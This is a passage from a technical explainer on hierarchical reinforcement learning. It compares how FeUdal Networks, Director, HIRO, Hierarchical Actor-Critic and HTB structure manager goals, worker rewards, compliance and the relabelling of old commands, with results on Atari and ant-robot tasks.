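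π = softmax(U w), where w = φ(gₜ₋c + … + gₜ)

The softmax function turns the actions' scores into probabilities, with higher scores getting higher probabilities. The worker earns this intrinsic reward at each step:

rᴵₜ = (1/c) [cos(sₜ − sₜ₋₁, gₜ₋₁) + … + cos(sₜ − sₜ₋c, gₜ₋c)]

Each cosine compares the direction the latent state has moved since an earlier step with the goal the manager set at that step. It is 1 if the two directions match, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they are opposite. A worker that moved the state at 45 degrees to every recent goal would earn about 0.71. The cosine doesn't depend on the distance moved, so a tiny change in the right direction earns as much as a large one.

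The worker maximises R + αRᴵ, where R is the discounted task reward, Rᴵ is the discounted intrinsic reward and α is a weight between 0 and 1. Vezhnevets and colleagues relaxed Dayan and Hinton's rule, under which the worker receives only Rᴵ.

FeUdal Networks sets the manager's horizon c to 10 steps, but the manager still outputs a new goal at every step. The manager is slow because it learns from changes ten steps ahead and because its memory consists of ten groups of units that take turns updating. The worker's command is a sum over recent goals, so after an unexpected event it begins to change at once but takes about ten steps to change completely. An engineer would call this a filtered setpoint, whereas Jameson's manager held each setpoint fixed for the whole interval.

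### What the manager learns from disobedience

The manager trains on task reward alone, with this update:

change in gₜ ∝ (R − V) × gradient of cos(sₜ₊c − sₜ, gₜ)

V is the return the manager predicted. The goal turns toward the direction in which the latent state moved over the next c steps if the actual return was higher than V, and away from it if the return was lower.

The update treats the manager and worker as a single policy that chooses a change of state. Vezhnevets and colleagues assume that the direction of this change follows a von Mises-Fisher distribution, which is like a bell curve over directions, centred here on the goal. The log probability of any direction is then the cosine of its angle to the goal plus a constant, which makes the update a proper policy gradient, the standard method for improving a policy directly. The assumption holds only if the worker tends to follow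 the goals, which the intrinsic reward encourages.

Suppose the manager's goal points north in the latent space, the worker goes east, and the return is better than expected. Dayan and Hinton's manager would ignore this experience, while the FeUdal manager would turn its goal toward the east. The FeUdal manager wastes less data, but it may also learn to point wherever the worker was already going. The cosine similarity between the goal and the worker's movement would then be high even though the goal caused none of the movement, so a high intrinsic reward doesn't show that the goal influenced the worker.

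### Results on games

Vezhnevets and colleagues compared their system with a flat agent with recurrent memory and roughly as many parameters. They ran each method 100 times with randomly chosen settings and plotted the average score of the best five runs, so their curves show how each method performs when well tuned.

The best-known result for FeUdal Networks is on Montezuma's Revenge, an Atari game with deadly traps and very few rewards. The flat agent took over 300 million steps to score 400 points, the score for solving the first room, and then made no progress until about 900 million steps. FeUdal Networks solved the room in under 200 million steps and later scored up to 2,600 points. Many of the manager's goals pointed toward places, such as the ladder and the key, that other researchers had previously chosen by hand as subgoals.

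In this game, the FeUdal manager's discount was 0.999 per step and the flat agent's was 0.99. A reward 400 steps away therefore had a weight of 0.67 for the manager and 0.018 for the flat agent. Some of the FeUdal agent's advantage may come from this longer horizon, although a flat agent might not have been able to learn with it.

FeUdal Networks scored higher than the flat agent on five of ten other Atari games: Ms. Pacman, Amidar, Gravitar, Enduro and Frostbite. On Frostbite it scored about seven times as much as the other agents. The two tied on Hero and Space Invaders, and the flat agent scored higher on Seaquest, Breakout and Alien. On Seaquest and Breakout, FeUdal Networks did best with the shorter horizon, a discount of 0.95, and Vezhnevets and colleagues conclude that credit over long delays matters little in these two games. FeUdal Networks also did better on four 3D tasks that required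 memory, such as returning to a hidden platform in a pool from a new starting place.

### Taking the system apart

They then removed or replaced parts of the system one at a time:

| Change | Result |
| --- | --- |
| The worker's gradients train the goals, and there is no intrinsic reward | Much worse |
| The manager learns its goals as ordinary continuous actions | Much worse |
| Goals are target states instead of directions | Much worse |
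| The worker gets only intrinsic reward | Better than the three changes above, but worse than the full system |
| The manager looks one step ahead (c = 1) | Worse, but less so than with the other changes |
| The manager has an ordinary recurrent memory | Complete failure |

The first change makes the goal just another internal signal in one large network, with no meaning that the manager and worker have to share. Its poor result suggests that training the two layers separately contributes a lot. The result for c = 1 fits less well with the idea of a slow manager. Much of the benefit remained even though the manager learned only from changes over a single step, so some of the benefit probably comes from having a second learning signal in the latent space. However, this version kept the slow memory, which was essential, so its manager wasn't fully fast.

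"FeUdal Networks for Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning" tested the goals' influence more directly by holding them fixed. In Seaquest, the worker received a single goal for a whole episode, chosen at random from goals recorded during ordinary play. With different fixed goals, the submarine stayed in different areas of the screen, and one goal made it swim up for oxygen. In the pool task, random goals held for 200 steps also produced different paths. The goals clearly influenced the worker, but these plots show where the agent went in the game, not whether the latent state moved in the commanded direction, so they don't establish compliance. The flat agent also beat FeUdal Networks on Seaquest, so influence over the worker didn't guarantee a better score.

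Atari agents usually repeat each chosen action for four frames. In another test, Vezhnevets and colleagues let a trained system choose an action on every frame, after making c and the spacing of the manager's memory four times longer and adjusting the discounts. After further training, it did better than systems trained from scratch at the new rate. The earlier training helped it in every game they tried, but helped the flat agent only in Ms. Pacman. In control terms, the slow layer's plan remained useful when the inner loop ran four times faster. But both layers were transferred and trained further, so the test doesn't show that a manager could direct a worker it had never been trained with.

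### Can the worker ignore the manager?

Vezhnevets and colleagues say that the worker's design ensures that goals always influence its actions. The matrix φ has no bias, so the worker can't add a constant after the multiplication. They argue that the worker could ignore the manager only if φ produced the same non-zero vector w for every goal, which is impossible without a bias.

The goal doesn't always influence the worker's actions, because its effect depends on the matrix U. If all the rows of U are equal, every action gets the same score, and the softmax gives every action the same probability whatever the goal. The worker computes U afresh at each step, so this could happen in some states and not in others. A worker that acts at random is rarely useful, however.

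If the manager used every direction, including opposite ones, a random worker would be the only kind that could ignore it completely. Reversing the goal reverses the sign of every score, so any preference between two actions also reverses. In practice, though, a manager's goals may cluster. Suppose every goal has a component of 0.8 along some fixed direction. Then φ can pick out this component and discard the rest. The sum of ten such goals always gives 8 times the same vector, so w is constant and not zero. The worker can now use U to encode any flat policy it likes. The goals themselves have supplied the missing bias. (Vezhnevets and colleagues occasionally replace the manager's goal with a random one to encourage exploration, which would disturb this arrangement but only for a few steps at a time.)

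A goal can influence the worker without making it comply. For example, if a goal pointing right gives a worker's two actions scores of 2 for right and −2 for left, the worker goes right with probability 0.98. Flipping the sign of every number in U swaps the scores, so the worker goes left with probability 0.98. The goal influences the worker as much as before, but the worker does the opposite of what the manager ordered. Only the reward can teach the worker to go the way the goal points.

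Avila Pires, Behbahani and colleagues (2023) report in *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning in Complex 3D Environments* that their worker often ignored its goal, even though it received the goal as an input and earned reward only for reaching it. This continued until they also trained the worker to predict the goal from the features it had extracted from the current observation. Their architecture is different from FeUdal Networks, so this doesn't show that the FeUdal worker ignored its goals.

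### Task reward for the worker

In the table above, FeUdal Networks scored higher when the worker also received task reward than in the strictly feudal version, where it received only intrinsic reward. When Vezhnevets and colleagues varied α with other settings fixed, higher values clearly went with higher scores in Gravitar and Amidar, but in other games the best value could be below 1.

With the combined reward, a worker disobeys when the task return it gains is more than α times the intrinsic return it loses. Suppose obeying brings a task return of 1 and an intrinsic return of 4, while disobeying brings 3 and 1. With α = 0.5, the total is 3 for obeying and 3.5 for disobeying, so the worker disobeys. With α = 1, the totals are 5 and 4, so it obeys.

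How often this happens depends on how common task rewards are. In Montezuma's Revenge, the worker's discount was 0.99, so a perfect cosine of 1 at every step would add up to 100, or 50 if α is 0.5. A single task reward of 1 that is 100 steps away adds only 0.37. During long stretches without reward, the worker's objective is therefore almost purely feudal. In a game that gives points every few steps, the task reward has much more weight.

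A worker that receives task reward as well as reward for meeting the manager's goal can disobey in useful ways. If the manager sends it toward a door that has just closed, it has a reason to go around, which may still serve the manager's purpose. But it can also ignore the manager and solve the task alone, as Jameson's lower controller did when it shared the manager's reward. Either behavior could improve the score, so a better score alone doesn't show which one occurred.

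Klissarov and colleagues wrote that nobody had thoroughly examined the tradeoffs in combining the two rewards. They mention later work by Sutton in which options that took the task reward into account were much more useful for planning than options that ignored it. They also mention an approach that treats the balance as a constrained optimisation problem and adjusts the weight on each reward during training. The theory leaves the question open. For example, *Convergence and stability of Q-learning in Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning* (2025) lets the designer choose the worker's reward and assumes that it has a finite upper limit.

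*Deep Hierarchical Planning from Pixels* (Hafner, Lee and colleagues, 2022) takes a stricter view, arguing that needing to give the worker task reward calls into question the benefit of having a manager. It adds that FeUdal Networks did not show clear benefits over its flat baseline. This is fair for the games where the flat agent won, but seems too harsh given the results on Montezuma's Revenge and Frostbite. Hafner, Lee and colleagues designed their own system, Director, to work without task reward for the worker.

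### Director

Director first learns a world model, a network that compresses images into a list of 1,024 numbers and predicts how this list will change after each action. The manager and worker then train on trajectories that the model generates. Each trajectory lasts 16 steps, and the manager chooses a goal every 8 steps, so it makes two decisions per trajectory. Learned value functions estimate the rewards that would come after the trajectory ends.

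Choosing 1,024 numbers directly would be hard for the manager, so Director trains another network, the goal autoencoder, to compress each state into eight symbols with eight possible values each. The manager picks a value for each symbol, which allows about 16.8 million codes, and the autoencoder turns the chosen code back into a full state for the worker to aim at. In tests, a manager that chose the 1,024 numbers directly did surprisingly well in some environments but failed in those with sparser rewards.

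The worker earns the following reward, where g is the goal, s is the new state and m is the larger of their two lengths:

r = (g / m) · (s / m)

When the goal and state vectors have the same length, the reward is the cosine of the angle between them. If the state points in the goal's direction but is only half as long, the reward is 0.5, while the cosine would be 1. Hafner and colleagues made the reward depend on length because a worker rewarded by the cosine alone could stay near the origin of the latent space, where a small movement is enough to match any direction. They also tried the ordinary distance between goal and state, which worked much worse. Their explanation is that when a goal is zero in some dimensions, the worker can ignore those dimensions under their reward but not under a distance reward.

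The manager earns task reward plus a small bonus for reaching states that the autoencoder reconstructs badly, which are usually unfamiliar. The worker earns only the goal reward and estimates future goal reward beyond the eighth step as if the goal would never change. The manager can therefore set goals that take much longer than 8 steps to reach, and often learns to choose the most distant ones the worker can achieve.

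Hafner and colleagues tested Director on a four-legged robot in four mazes. The robot saw only through its own camera, received reward only at the goal, and had 3,000 steps per episode. Director learned to reach the goal in all four. Dreamer, the flat agent on which they based Director, succeeded only in the smallest. A flat agent with an exploration bonus made some early progress there, but its movements were so chaotic that the robot often flipped over. Director also solved all four versions of a puzzle in which the agent must step on three to six coloured pads in the right order. The flat agent with the bonus failed completely with six pads.

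Director needed the exploration bonus to learn the robot mazes, but only the manager could receive it, because giving it to the worker as well made the leg movements too chaotic. Much of the gain in these tasks may therefore come from exploring in long, coherent stretches, which the hierarchy makes possible. The bonus wasn't necessary in ordinary benchmarks that require little planning.

On these ordinary benchmarks, which included 55 Atari games and 20 simulated control tasks, Hafner and colleagues compared workers with and without task reward. With only the goal reward, Director learned successfully across a wide range of tasks but scored lower overall than Dreamer. With task reward added at half the weight of the goal reward, it matched Dreamer and had a higher median score relative to human players on Atari. They conclude that task reward for the worker is "not as important as expected".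 Director and FeUdal Networks both scored better with task reward, but Director learned without it on many more tasks than earlier hierarchies had.

Director's standard worker never receives task reward, so its success on the task is good evidence that the manager's goals are directing it. FeUdal Networks' main results can't provide this evidence because the worker there also receives task reward. Director's worker is still indirectly exposed to task reward, because the world model is also trained to predict it, so the features used to measure whether the worker meets its goals carry some information about the task.

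Director can also turn its goals into images, which show how much the manager leaves to the worker. In a robot maze, the goals were a coloured wall, then the reward object, then the wall behind that object. In Pong, the goal was a higher score on the display, and the worker had to work out how to beat the opponent. Hafner and colleagues noticed that the manager often sets goals like this when a task is easy for the worker. A worker that meets such a goal also achieves the manager's purpose, but only because the manager has passed down the whole task. The slow layer therefore gives little guidance about how to play.

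In another game, the worker reached the balloons shown in its goals even when the walls in the goal image had the wrong texture. It had learned to focus on the parts of a goal it could achieve, and partly meeting the goal was enough for the task.

### Later designs

FeUdal Networks remains a standard point of comparison. *HERAKLES* (2025), a paper about language-model agents, includes a reimplementation with the same 10-step horizon among its baselines. The basic feudal reward scheme is also still in use. In *S3* (2026), the worker's reward depends only on how close it gets to the subgoal, while the manager receives the environment's reward plus a bonus.

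Avila Pires and colleagues taught the worker about the task without giving it task reward. The worker learns from stored experience by treating a later moment in a trajectory as the goal. They more often sampled stretches in which the environment had given a reward, so the worker practised mostly goals that were likely to matter. Their agent was competitive with a strong flat agent on eight difficult 3D tasks, scoring slightly higher somewhat more often. However, its high-level decisions typically averaged only 1 to 2.5 steps, because it could also choose single actions directly. Giving it access to longer behaviours could make it perform worse.

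*Hierarchical Message-Passing Policies for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025) rewards each worker with its manager's advantage, which is how much better the interval turned out for the manager than it had expected. Using an approximation, the paper derives that workers who maximise this reward also maximise the objective of the whole system. This is nearly the opposite of reward hiding. A worker gets no reward for following a bad goal, but the reward also doesn't measure whether the worker followed the goal.

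Other researchers have dropped the worker's reward entirely. In *Learning When to Cooperate Under Heterogeneous Goals* (2026), the manager learns to choose goals by reinforcement learning, while the worker learns by imitating recorded behaviour. The system has already labelled this behaviour with the goals it seemed to serve. This worker has no intrinsic reward to exploit, but its skills are limited by the behaviour it can copy.

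Later work has also changed Director's manager. *Predictive Reachability for Embodiment Selection in Mobile Manipulation Behaviors* (2024) adapts it to a robot arm on a moving base. A manager rewarded for progress toward goals taken from demonstrations guided the robot well, while one with Director's exploration bonus performed poorly. Without a manager, the worker was less successful, mainly because it failed to bring the base close enough to its target. *Exploring the limits of Hierarchical World Models in Reinforcement Learning* (2024) criticises Director for predicting only one step at a time, which leaves its manager without a long-range model of its own to plan with.

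*When to Re-Plan* (Chadha, 2026) applies FeUdal-style goals outside reinforcement learning, in a network that solves visual puzzles by repeatedly updating its hidden state. A slow module sets a direction every P updates, and a penalty encourages the fast module's hidden state to move that way. The training loss was 1.640 without goals, 1.674 with P = 1, and 1.544 with P = 3, although five repeated runs at P = 3 averaged 1.595. In FeUdal Networks, by contrast, looking only one step ahead hurt performance relatively little.

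The goal weight λ mattered as much as the timing. The best value Chadha found was 0.05, and at 0.20 or more the network did worse than with no goals. In a separate test at λ = 0.10, learned goals raised the loss from 1.227 to 1.327, whereas random directions left it almost unchanged at 1.230. Chadha interprets this to mean that a strongly enforced goal pulls the fast module away from the task. The result with random directions also suggests that the fast module can learn to ignore a command that carries no useful information. These are training losses, and most of them come from single runs. On puzzles held out from training, goals lowered the loss only from 2.316 to 2.308.

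## States as subgoals, and relabelling past commands

In FeUdal Networks and Director, the manager sets goals in a learned space, so the meaning of a goal can drift during training. Goals can instead use quantities that the environment already provides, such as a robot's position and joint angles. HIRO, introduced in *Data-Efficient Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning* (Nachum, Lee and colleagues, 2018), takes this approach. Its worker is a goal-conditioned policy, which receives a goal as well as the state, so a single network can learn to pursue many goals.

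### A target that stays in place

Nachum and colleagues tested HIRO on a simulated four-legged robot known as the ant. Each decision interval works as follows:

1. The manager observes the state s and outputs a goal g, which is the change in state that the worker should bring about over the next c steps. If the ant is at position 3 and the goal is +5, the target is position 8.
2. The worker picks an action based on the state and the goal.
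3. After each step, a fixed formula updates the goal to g′ = s + g − s′, where s′ is the new state. If the ant has moved from 3 to 4, the goal becomes +4 and the target is still 8.
4. The worker earns r = −‖s + g − s′‖, the negative of the distance that remains. Here it earns −4.
5. At the end of the interval, the manager stores a record of the starting state, the goal, the sum of the task rewards and the final state.

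Without step 3, the target would recede by one unit for every unit the ant covered.

The goal includes the position of the ant's body and the pose of its limbs. A single distance combines the errors in both, so a worker can partly make up for standing in the wrong place by holding its legs in the right pose, earning reward without serving its purpose. But these goals make compliance easy to measure, because the goal and the outcome are in the same units and an experimenter can subtract one from the other. The FeUdal cosine reward ignores distance, so it can't provide this measure. Goals of this kind also give the worker useful feedback from its first steps.

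### Why old records mislead the manager

FeUdal Networks learns from fresh experience and then discards it. HIRO uses off-policy learning, which keeps past experience in a replay buffer and trains on it many times, so a robot needs less practice. Nachum and colleagues report that HIRO learned its tasks in a few million steps, or a few days of real-time interaction.

The worker can safely reuse its old records. Each one contains a state, an action and the state that followed, and the same torque on the same joint in the same state has the same effect however old the record is. The manager's action is a goal, though, and its effect depends on the worker. As the worker learns, the same goal in the same state starts to lead somewhere else, which is how non-stationarity appears in practice. HIRO's buffer holds 200,000 of the manager's records, which cover 2 million steps if the manager decides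 every 10. The worker updates its policy after every step, so the oldest records may come from a worker 2 million updates out of date.

Suppose a robot moves along a straight track and earns a task reward of 1 for each unit it moves forward. The manager sets a goal every two steps. Early in training, it sets a goal of +5, but the worker moves only one unit per step and ends up at +2. The manager's record contains a goal of +5 and a reward of 2.

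By now the worker has learned to cover half of the remaining distance at each step. Given the goal +5, it would move 2.5 and then 1.25, reaching +3.75 and earning 3.75. The old record understates the value of +5 by 1.75, and a manager that trains on many such records may avoid a goal that has become useful.

### HIRO's correction

HIRO changes the goal in the old record and leaves the rest alone. It looks for the goal that would have made the current worker take the actions in the record. Each candidate goal g̃ gets this score:

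score = −½ Σ ‖aᵢ − μ(sᵢ, g̃ᵢ)‖²

Here sᵢ and aᵢ are the state and action recorded at step i, μ is the worker's current policy, and g̃ᵢ is the candidate goal after the updates in step 3 above. If the worker explores by adding random noise to its actions, this score is proportional to the log probability of the old actions, apart from a constant.

HIRO scores ten candidates: the original goal, the change the worker actually achieved, and eight samples from a normal distribution centred on that change, with a standard deviation of a quarter of the allowed range. The manager trains on the record with the highest-scoring candidate as its goal. The table shows four candidates for the robot on the track, whose recorded actions were 1 and 1.

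| Candidate goal | Current worker's actions at the recorded positions | Sum of squared differences |
| --- | --- | --- |
| +5 (original) | 2.5, 2.0 | 3.25 |
| +3.4 (random) | 1.7, 1.2 | 0.53 |
| +2 (achieved) | 1.0, 0.5 | 0.25 |
| +1 (random) | 0.5, 0.0 | 1.25 |

The goal of +2 has the smallest difference, so it replaces the manager's original goal of +5 in the record. The new goal matches the change the worker achieved.

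Relabelling the command makes the record approximately true again. If the manager set +2 today, the worker would reach +1.5, so the record is wrong by 0.5 instead of 1.75. The manager can learn from the old experience without waiting for the worker to stop changing.

HIRO can choose a goal other than the achieved change. If one of the random candidates had been +2.5, its sum of squared differences would have been 0.125 and HIRO would have chosen it. That would be the better choice, since the current worker would reach +1.875 if the manager set +2.5. HIRO is designed to find a goal that explains the worker's actions, whether or not the worker met it.

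Nachum and colleagues also tried keeping the original goal and weighting each record by how likely the current worker would be to take the same actions. The weight is a product of one ratio per step, so it can become very large or very small. Over ten steps, a ratio of 1.25 at each step gives a weight of about 9.3, while a ratio of 0.8 gives about 0.11. They found that the weighted estimates varied too much to be useful.

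Wang, Tang and colleagues (2023), in *Guided Cooperation in Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning via Model-based Rollout*, object that HIRO's score tests the current worker in states it might never visit. In the table, the second action for the +5 candidate is 2.0 because the recorded position after one step was 1. The current worker would already be at 2.5 and move only 1.25. To reduce this error, they train a model to predict the next state and gradually blend its predictions into the recorded states as the interval goes on. The change is modest, since with their settings and a ten-step interval, the recorded state would still make up about two-thirds of the blend at the last action.

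They also found that relabelling gives the manager goals unlike those it had been setting, which made training unstable. Their remedy, soft relabelling, shifts the original goal a fixed distance toward the best candidate. Both very small and very large shifts reduced performance.

HIRO's original relabelling method is still in use. *Hierarchical Deep Deterministic Policy Gradient for Autonomous Maze Navigation of Mobile Robots* (2025) relabels the manager's goals using ten candidates, including the original goal and the achieved change.

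### The ant tasks

Nachum and colleagues tested HIRO on four tasks. In Gather, the ant collects apples and avoids bombs. In Maze, it walks to the end of a U-shaped corridor. In Push, a movable block stands in the way, and the ant has to go around it and push it aside, because walking straight ahead jams the block in front of the target. In Fall, the ant must push a block into a chasm and walk across it.

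The score in Gather is the number of apples minus the number of bombs. In the other tasks, it is the share of episodes in which the ant finishes within 5 units of the target; the corridors are 8 units wide. Each figure is the score of the best policy from 10 million steps of training, averaged over 10 runs.

| Method | Gather | Maze | Push | Fall |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| HIRO | 3.02 | 0.99 | 0.92 | 0.66 |
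| HIRO with a FeUdal cosine reward | 0.85 | 0.16 | 0.06 | 0.07 |
| HIRO with goals in a learned space | 0.03 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| HIRO, always relabelling near the achieved change | 0.41 | 0 | 0.56 | 0.01 |
| SNN4HRL (skills learned first, then frozen) | 1.92 | 0 | 0.02 | 0 |
| VIME (flat, with an exploration bonus) | 1.42 | 0 | 0.02 | 0 |

The second to fourth rows each show HIRO with one part changed to resemble FeUdal Networks. A version with all three changes scored 0.01 in Gather and zero elsewhere. This version only approximates FeUdal Networks, whose code was not public at the time. Nachum and colleagues also left out its slow memory because the ant tasks don't need it, although Vezhnevets and colleagues had found it essential in games.

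The fourth row is the most relevant to relabelling. In that version, the new goal was always close to the achieved change in state, whether or not it explained the worker's actions, and HIRO lost most of its performance. Checking the new goal against the current worker therefore seems to matter a great deal.

Yet HIRO often learned fairly well without relabelling. Training on uncorrected records mainly hurt performance in Push and Fall, the two tasks that involve moving a block. So non-stationarity is a problem, but an uncorrected system doesn't always fail, and a poor correction can give worse results than no correction.

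Nachum and colleagues also tried to avoid the problem by training the worker on random goals for 2 million steps, then freezing it before training the manager. Jameson had trained his cart-and-pole controllers in the same order. Freezing the worker makes the manager's task stationary. This version beat HIRO in Gather, which Nachum and colleagues take as a sign that their correction could be improved, but it did worse than HIRO in the harder navigation tasks. They argue that this is because those tasks need different movements at different stages, and a worker that keeps learning can specialise as the ant reaches new parts of the environment.

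In another version, they replaced the goals in the worker's stored experience with random ones, so it could learn about many goals from the same experience. Learning was faster at first but soon levelled off, perhaps because the worker had to learn almost any goal instead of just the ones the manager would set. Dayan and Hinton had worried about the same waste in their maze. A single policy with no manager made almost no progress on any of the tasks.

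### Hierarchical Actor-Critic

HIRO's correction relabels past commands based on what the current worker would do. Levy, Platt and colleagues (2017), in *Learning Multi-Level Hierarchies with Hindsight*, instead train the manager as if the worker were already perfect. Hierarchical Actor-Critic (HAC), their system, can have more than two levels. Each level above the lowest sets a target state for the level below, which has at most H attempts to reach it. If the lower level reaches the target early, control returns immediately to the level above, as it does when an option ends.

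Levy and colleagues note that the same command can lead to different results because the worker keeps learning and explores by adding random noise to its actions. A perfect worker would do neither, so the manager's learning problem would stay the same throughout training. HAC simulates such a worker with hindsight actions. When the worker misses its target, HAC replaces the target in the manager's records with the state the worker reached.

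In the track example, relabelling changes the target from +5 to +2. A perfect worker could reach +2 in two steps, since the clumsy worker just did. The new record is therefore correct for a perfect worker, however much the real worker changes.

This works only if the reward doesn't depend on the route, because a perfect worker might take a different route to the same place. HAC therefore gives the manager a reward of −1 for each decision until it reaches the final goal, and 0 when it does, so the best manager reaches the goal in the fewest decisions. A reward for collecting apples along the way would not fit this scheme.

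With this sparse reward, the manager may never reach the goal early in training, so every record would contain a reward of −1. HAC solves this with hindsight goals, adapted from *Hindsight Experience Replay* (2017). That method helped a robot arm learn to push, slide and pick up objects from a reward that depended only on whether the object had reached its target. Standard reinforcement learning failed on these tasks with the same reward.

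Suppose the robot on the track is meant to reach +10 but ends up at +2. HAC makes a copy of the record in which +2 is the final goal and the manager receives the success reward of 0. The manager and worker both learn from such copies how to reach the places they happened to reach. The critic can then generalise to the goals of the real task.

### Testing whether the worker can obey

A manager that learns only from hindsight has records only of targets that the worker reached within H steps, so it has no data on a target 50 units away. Its value network still gives an estimate for that target, and if the estimate happens to be high, the manager will choose it. Dayan and Hinton's managers had a related weakness, because they did not learn from any attempt in which the worker disobeyed.

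HAC's solution is subgoal testing. In the experiments, the manager tested targets at random, 30% of the time. During a test, the worker follows its current policy without exploration noise. If the worker misses the target, HAC adds an extra record with the original target, a reward of −H and a discount of 0, so rewards after the miss don't count.

Levy and colleagues work out the effect of testing on three kinds of target. If even a perfect worker couldn't reach the target in H steps, every record of it is a penalty, so its value falls to −H. If the current worker can already reach it, testing barely changes its value. If only a better worker could reach it, its value is a weighted average of the hindsight value and the penalty. For example, with H at 10, a hindsight value of −2 and four hindsight records for each penalty, the average is −3.6. The manager may still choose such a target, but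 it favours an equally good one that the worker can reach now.

Without the tests, managers always learned to set targets that the worker couldn't reach in H steps and, as expected, learned high values for them. Levy and colleagues also tried penalising every miss, including those that happened while the worker was exploring. This performed much worse than testing without noise. They suggest that noise makes distant targets harder to hit, so the managers became too cautious and chose nearby ones. The managers then needed longer sequences of targets, which take longer to learn.

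HAC doesn't limit how far away a target can be, so the manager has to learn from these penalties which targets are reachable.

Three-level agents outperformed two-level agents, which outperformed flat ones, in every task Levy and colleagues tried. The tasks included grid worlds, a pendulum, a robot arm and the ant. The flat agents also used hindsight goals, so hindsight goals alone do not explain the advantage. The grid-world results are averaged over 50 trials, and the others over at least 7.

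The two-level version also beat HIRO on the pendulum, the arm and an ant task. Levy and colleagues argue that HIRO's manager may not be able to learn much until its worker's policy stabilises. But HIRO doesn't use hindsight goals, which help most when rewards are sparse, so the comparison doesn't show whether hindsight actions work better than HIRO's relabelling.

Wang and colleagues argue that HAC's relabelled targets suit the past worker rather than the current one, and so make non-stationarity worse. Levy and colleagues would presumably reply that a perfect worker could reach those targets too. The disagreement is partly about whether the manager should plan for the current worker or a perfect one. Planning for a perfect worker helps if the real one improves quickly. If the real worker never learns to reach some targets, the manager has to rely on the penalties to learn which ones. The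 later paper *Learning Functionally Decomposed Hierarchies for Continuous Control Tasks with Path Planning* (2020) adopted hindsight actions, hindsight goals and subgoal testing, and found all three effective.

### What relabelled records leave out

Relabelling hides the worker's failures to reach its targets. Suppose a manager sets a target of +5 a thousand times and the worker stops at +2 each time. After HAC's relabelling, the manager has a thousand records in which the target was +2 and the worker reached it. An engineer who calculated compliance from these records would get 100%, although the worker never reached the original target.

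HIRO's relabelled goals can differ from the change in state that the worker achieved, so its records may still contain misses. These misses aren't evidence of disobedience either, because the manager never set the relabelled goals.

HAC's penalties record some of the real misses. If 30% of the thousand commands were tests, there would be about 300 penalties. An engineer who knew the testing rate could use these to estimate how often the worker misses its targets, but the estimate would cover only the worker's behaviour without exploration noise and would mix results from different stages of training.

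It is safer to log compliance separately, when the worker finishes each interval. The log should contain the original goal, the achieved change, the task reward, whether the worker was exploring, and the tolerance for counting a goal as met. Levy and colleagues set their tolerances by hand, and a generous tolerance can make a worker appear to comply. On the track, stopping at +2 would meet a goal of +5 if the tolerance were 3.

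Relabelling doesn't always lose information in this way. Klissarov and colleagues describe Relay Policy Learning, which relabels demonstrations to produce one set of training data for the manager and another for the worker. No manager gave commands during the demonstrations, so relabelling can't hide missed ones.

### Learning the value of the original goal

Losing the original goal also affects what the manager learns. In *Hierarchical Time-Aware Bootstrapping for Off-Policy Subgoal Value Learning* (October 2026), Liu and Jing raise an objection to each method.

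They object that HAC needs a reward that doesn't depend on the route. If two workers reach the same place but one collects a reward of 1 and the other 10, replacing the target with the place they reached doesn't make their experiences interchangeable.

Their objection to HIRO is that relabelling changes which goal the manager learns about. On the track, the relabelled record trains the manager's estimate for +2 but does not directly update its estimate for +5, the goal it chose and must decide whether to choose again. Liu and Jing examined 16 systems they had trained with relabelling and found that only 27.9% of the relabelled training inputs kept the original goal.

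Their method, Hierarchical Time-aware Bootstrapping (HTB), uses the fact that the environment's response to an action doesn't depend on which goal the worker was pursuing. HTB can therefore learn from single steps of old intervals. It adds the number of steps t until the manager's next decision to the inputs of the value function. For a goal g and an action a in state s, the value is:

Q_t(s, g, a) = E[ r + V_{t−1}(s′, g′) ] if t > 1

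Q_1(s, g, a) = E[ r + γ V_c(s′, new goal) ]

Here r is the task reward, g′ is the goal after HIRO's update, and V is the value when the current worker chooses the action. While t > 1, the worker keeps the same goal. When t = 1, the manager chooses a new one and the countdown restarts from c. If the episode ends, the later value is zero.

In the old record on the track, the robot moved 1 unit and earned 1, with one step left and 4 units to go. The current worker would then move 2 units, so Q₂ for the old action is 1 + 2 = 3. If the current worker also chose the first action, it would move 2.5 units and then 1.25, so the command +5 now has a value of 2.5 + 1.25 = 3.75. Both values exclude any reward after the interval.

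HTB has to estimate the value of that 2.5-unit move, even though the old record contains only a 1-unit move. Liu and Jing prove that the update is correct on average for the actions in the records. Evaluating the current worker also requires either records of the actions it would take or a network that generalises well to them. HTB helps the network generalise by splitting the estimate into a value that all actions share and a separate correction for each action. In a test with both policies frozen, sharing the value reduced the average error for actions the network had not trained on from 8.50 to 1.13 on one task and from 50.45 to 19.29 on another.

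The resulting estimate also accounts for the worker missing its goals. If the worker usually stops short when commanded to move +5, the estimated value of that command is the value of stopping short. As long as the estimates are accurate, the manager can therefore learn, without HAC's special penalties, to avoid goals that the worker fails to meet.

Some versions of HTB still use HIRO's relabelling in one of the two updates that train the value function. That update adds up the recorded rewards for the rest of the interval, and the relabelling applies only to the actions in that part. With HTB's main settings, this update gets 95% of the weight in training, and the single-step update for the original goal gets the other 5%.

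The table shows success rates with HTB's main settings. The Push and Fall results come from five runs of 10 million steps, and the results for Reacher, a goal-reaching task, come from eight runs of 1 million steps.

| Task | HIRO, Liu and Jing's version | HTB with relabelling | HTB without relabelling |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fall | 9.6% | 32.8% | 24.4% |
| Push | 0.0% | 14.0% | 0.8% |
| Reacher-v1, sparse reward | 76.0% (without relabelling) | 32.4% | 96.1% |

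In Fall, HTB's advantage over HIRO was 23.2 percentage points, with a 95% interval from 8.8 to 39.2. In Push, the interval ran from 0 to 32.4, so the evidence is weak. The HIRO baseline is also weak. Nachum and colleagues reported 66% for HIRO in Fall and 92% in Push, far above every result in this table. They scored the best policy found during training, while Liu and Jing scored the policy at the end. Liu and Jing also say their version isn't an exact reproduction of the original training software. HTB improved on Liu and Jing's version of HIRO, but it may not improve on the original.

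The Reacher results are strong evidence against relabelling. Liu and Jing compared versions of HTB with and without it across 64 settings of the Reacher tasks, and the average success rate was higher without it in 60 of them. In Push and Fall, whether relabelling helped depended on the weight given to the single-step update.

One possible reason is that the two updates interfere with each other. On Reacher-v1, Liu and Jing compared the directions in which the two updates moved the network's parameters. The cosine between them was 0.84 without relabelling and 0.31 with it, perhaps because relabelling meant the two updates were training the network on different goals.

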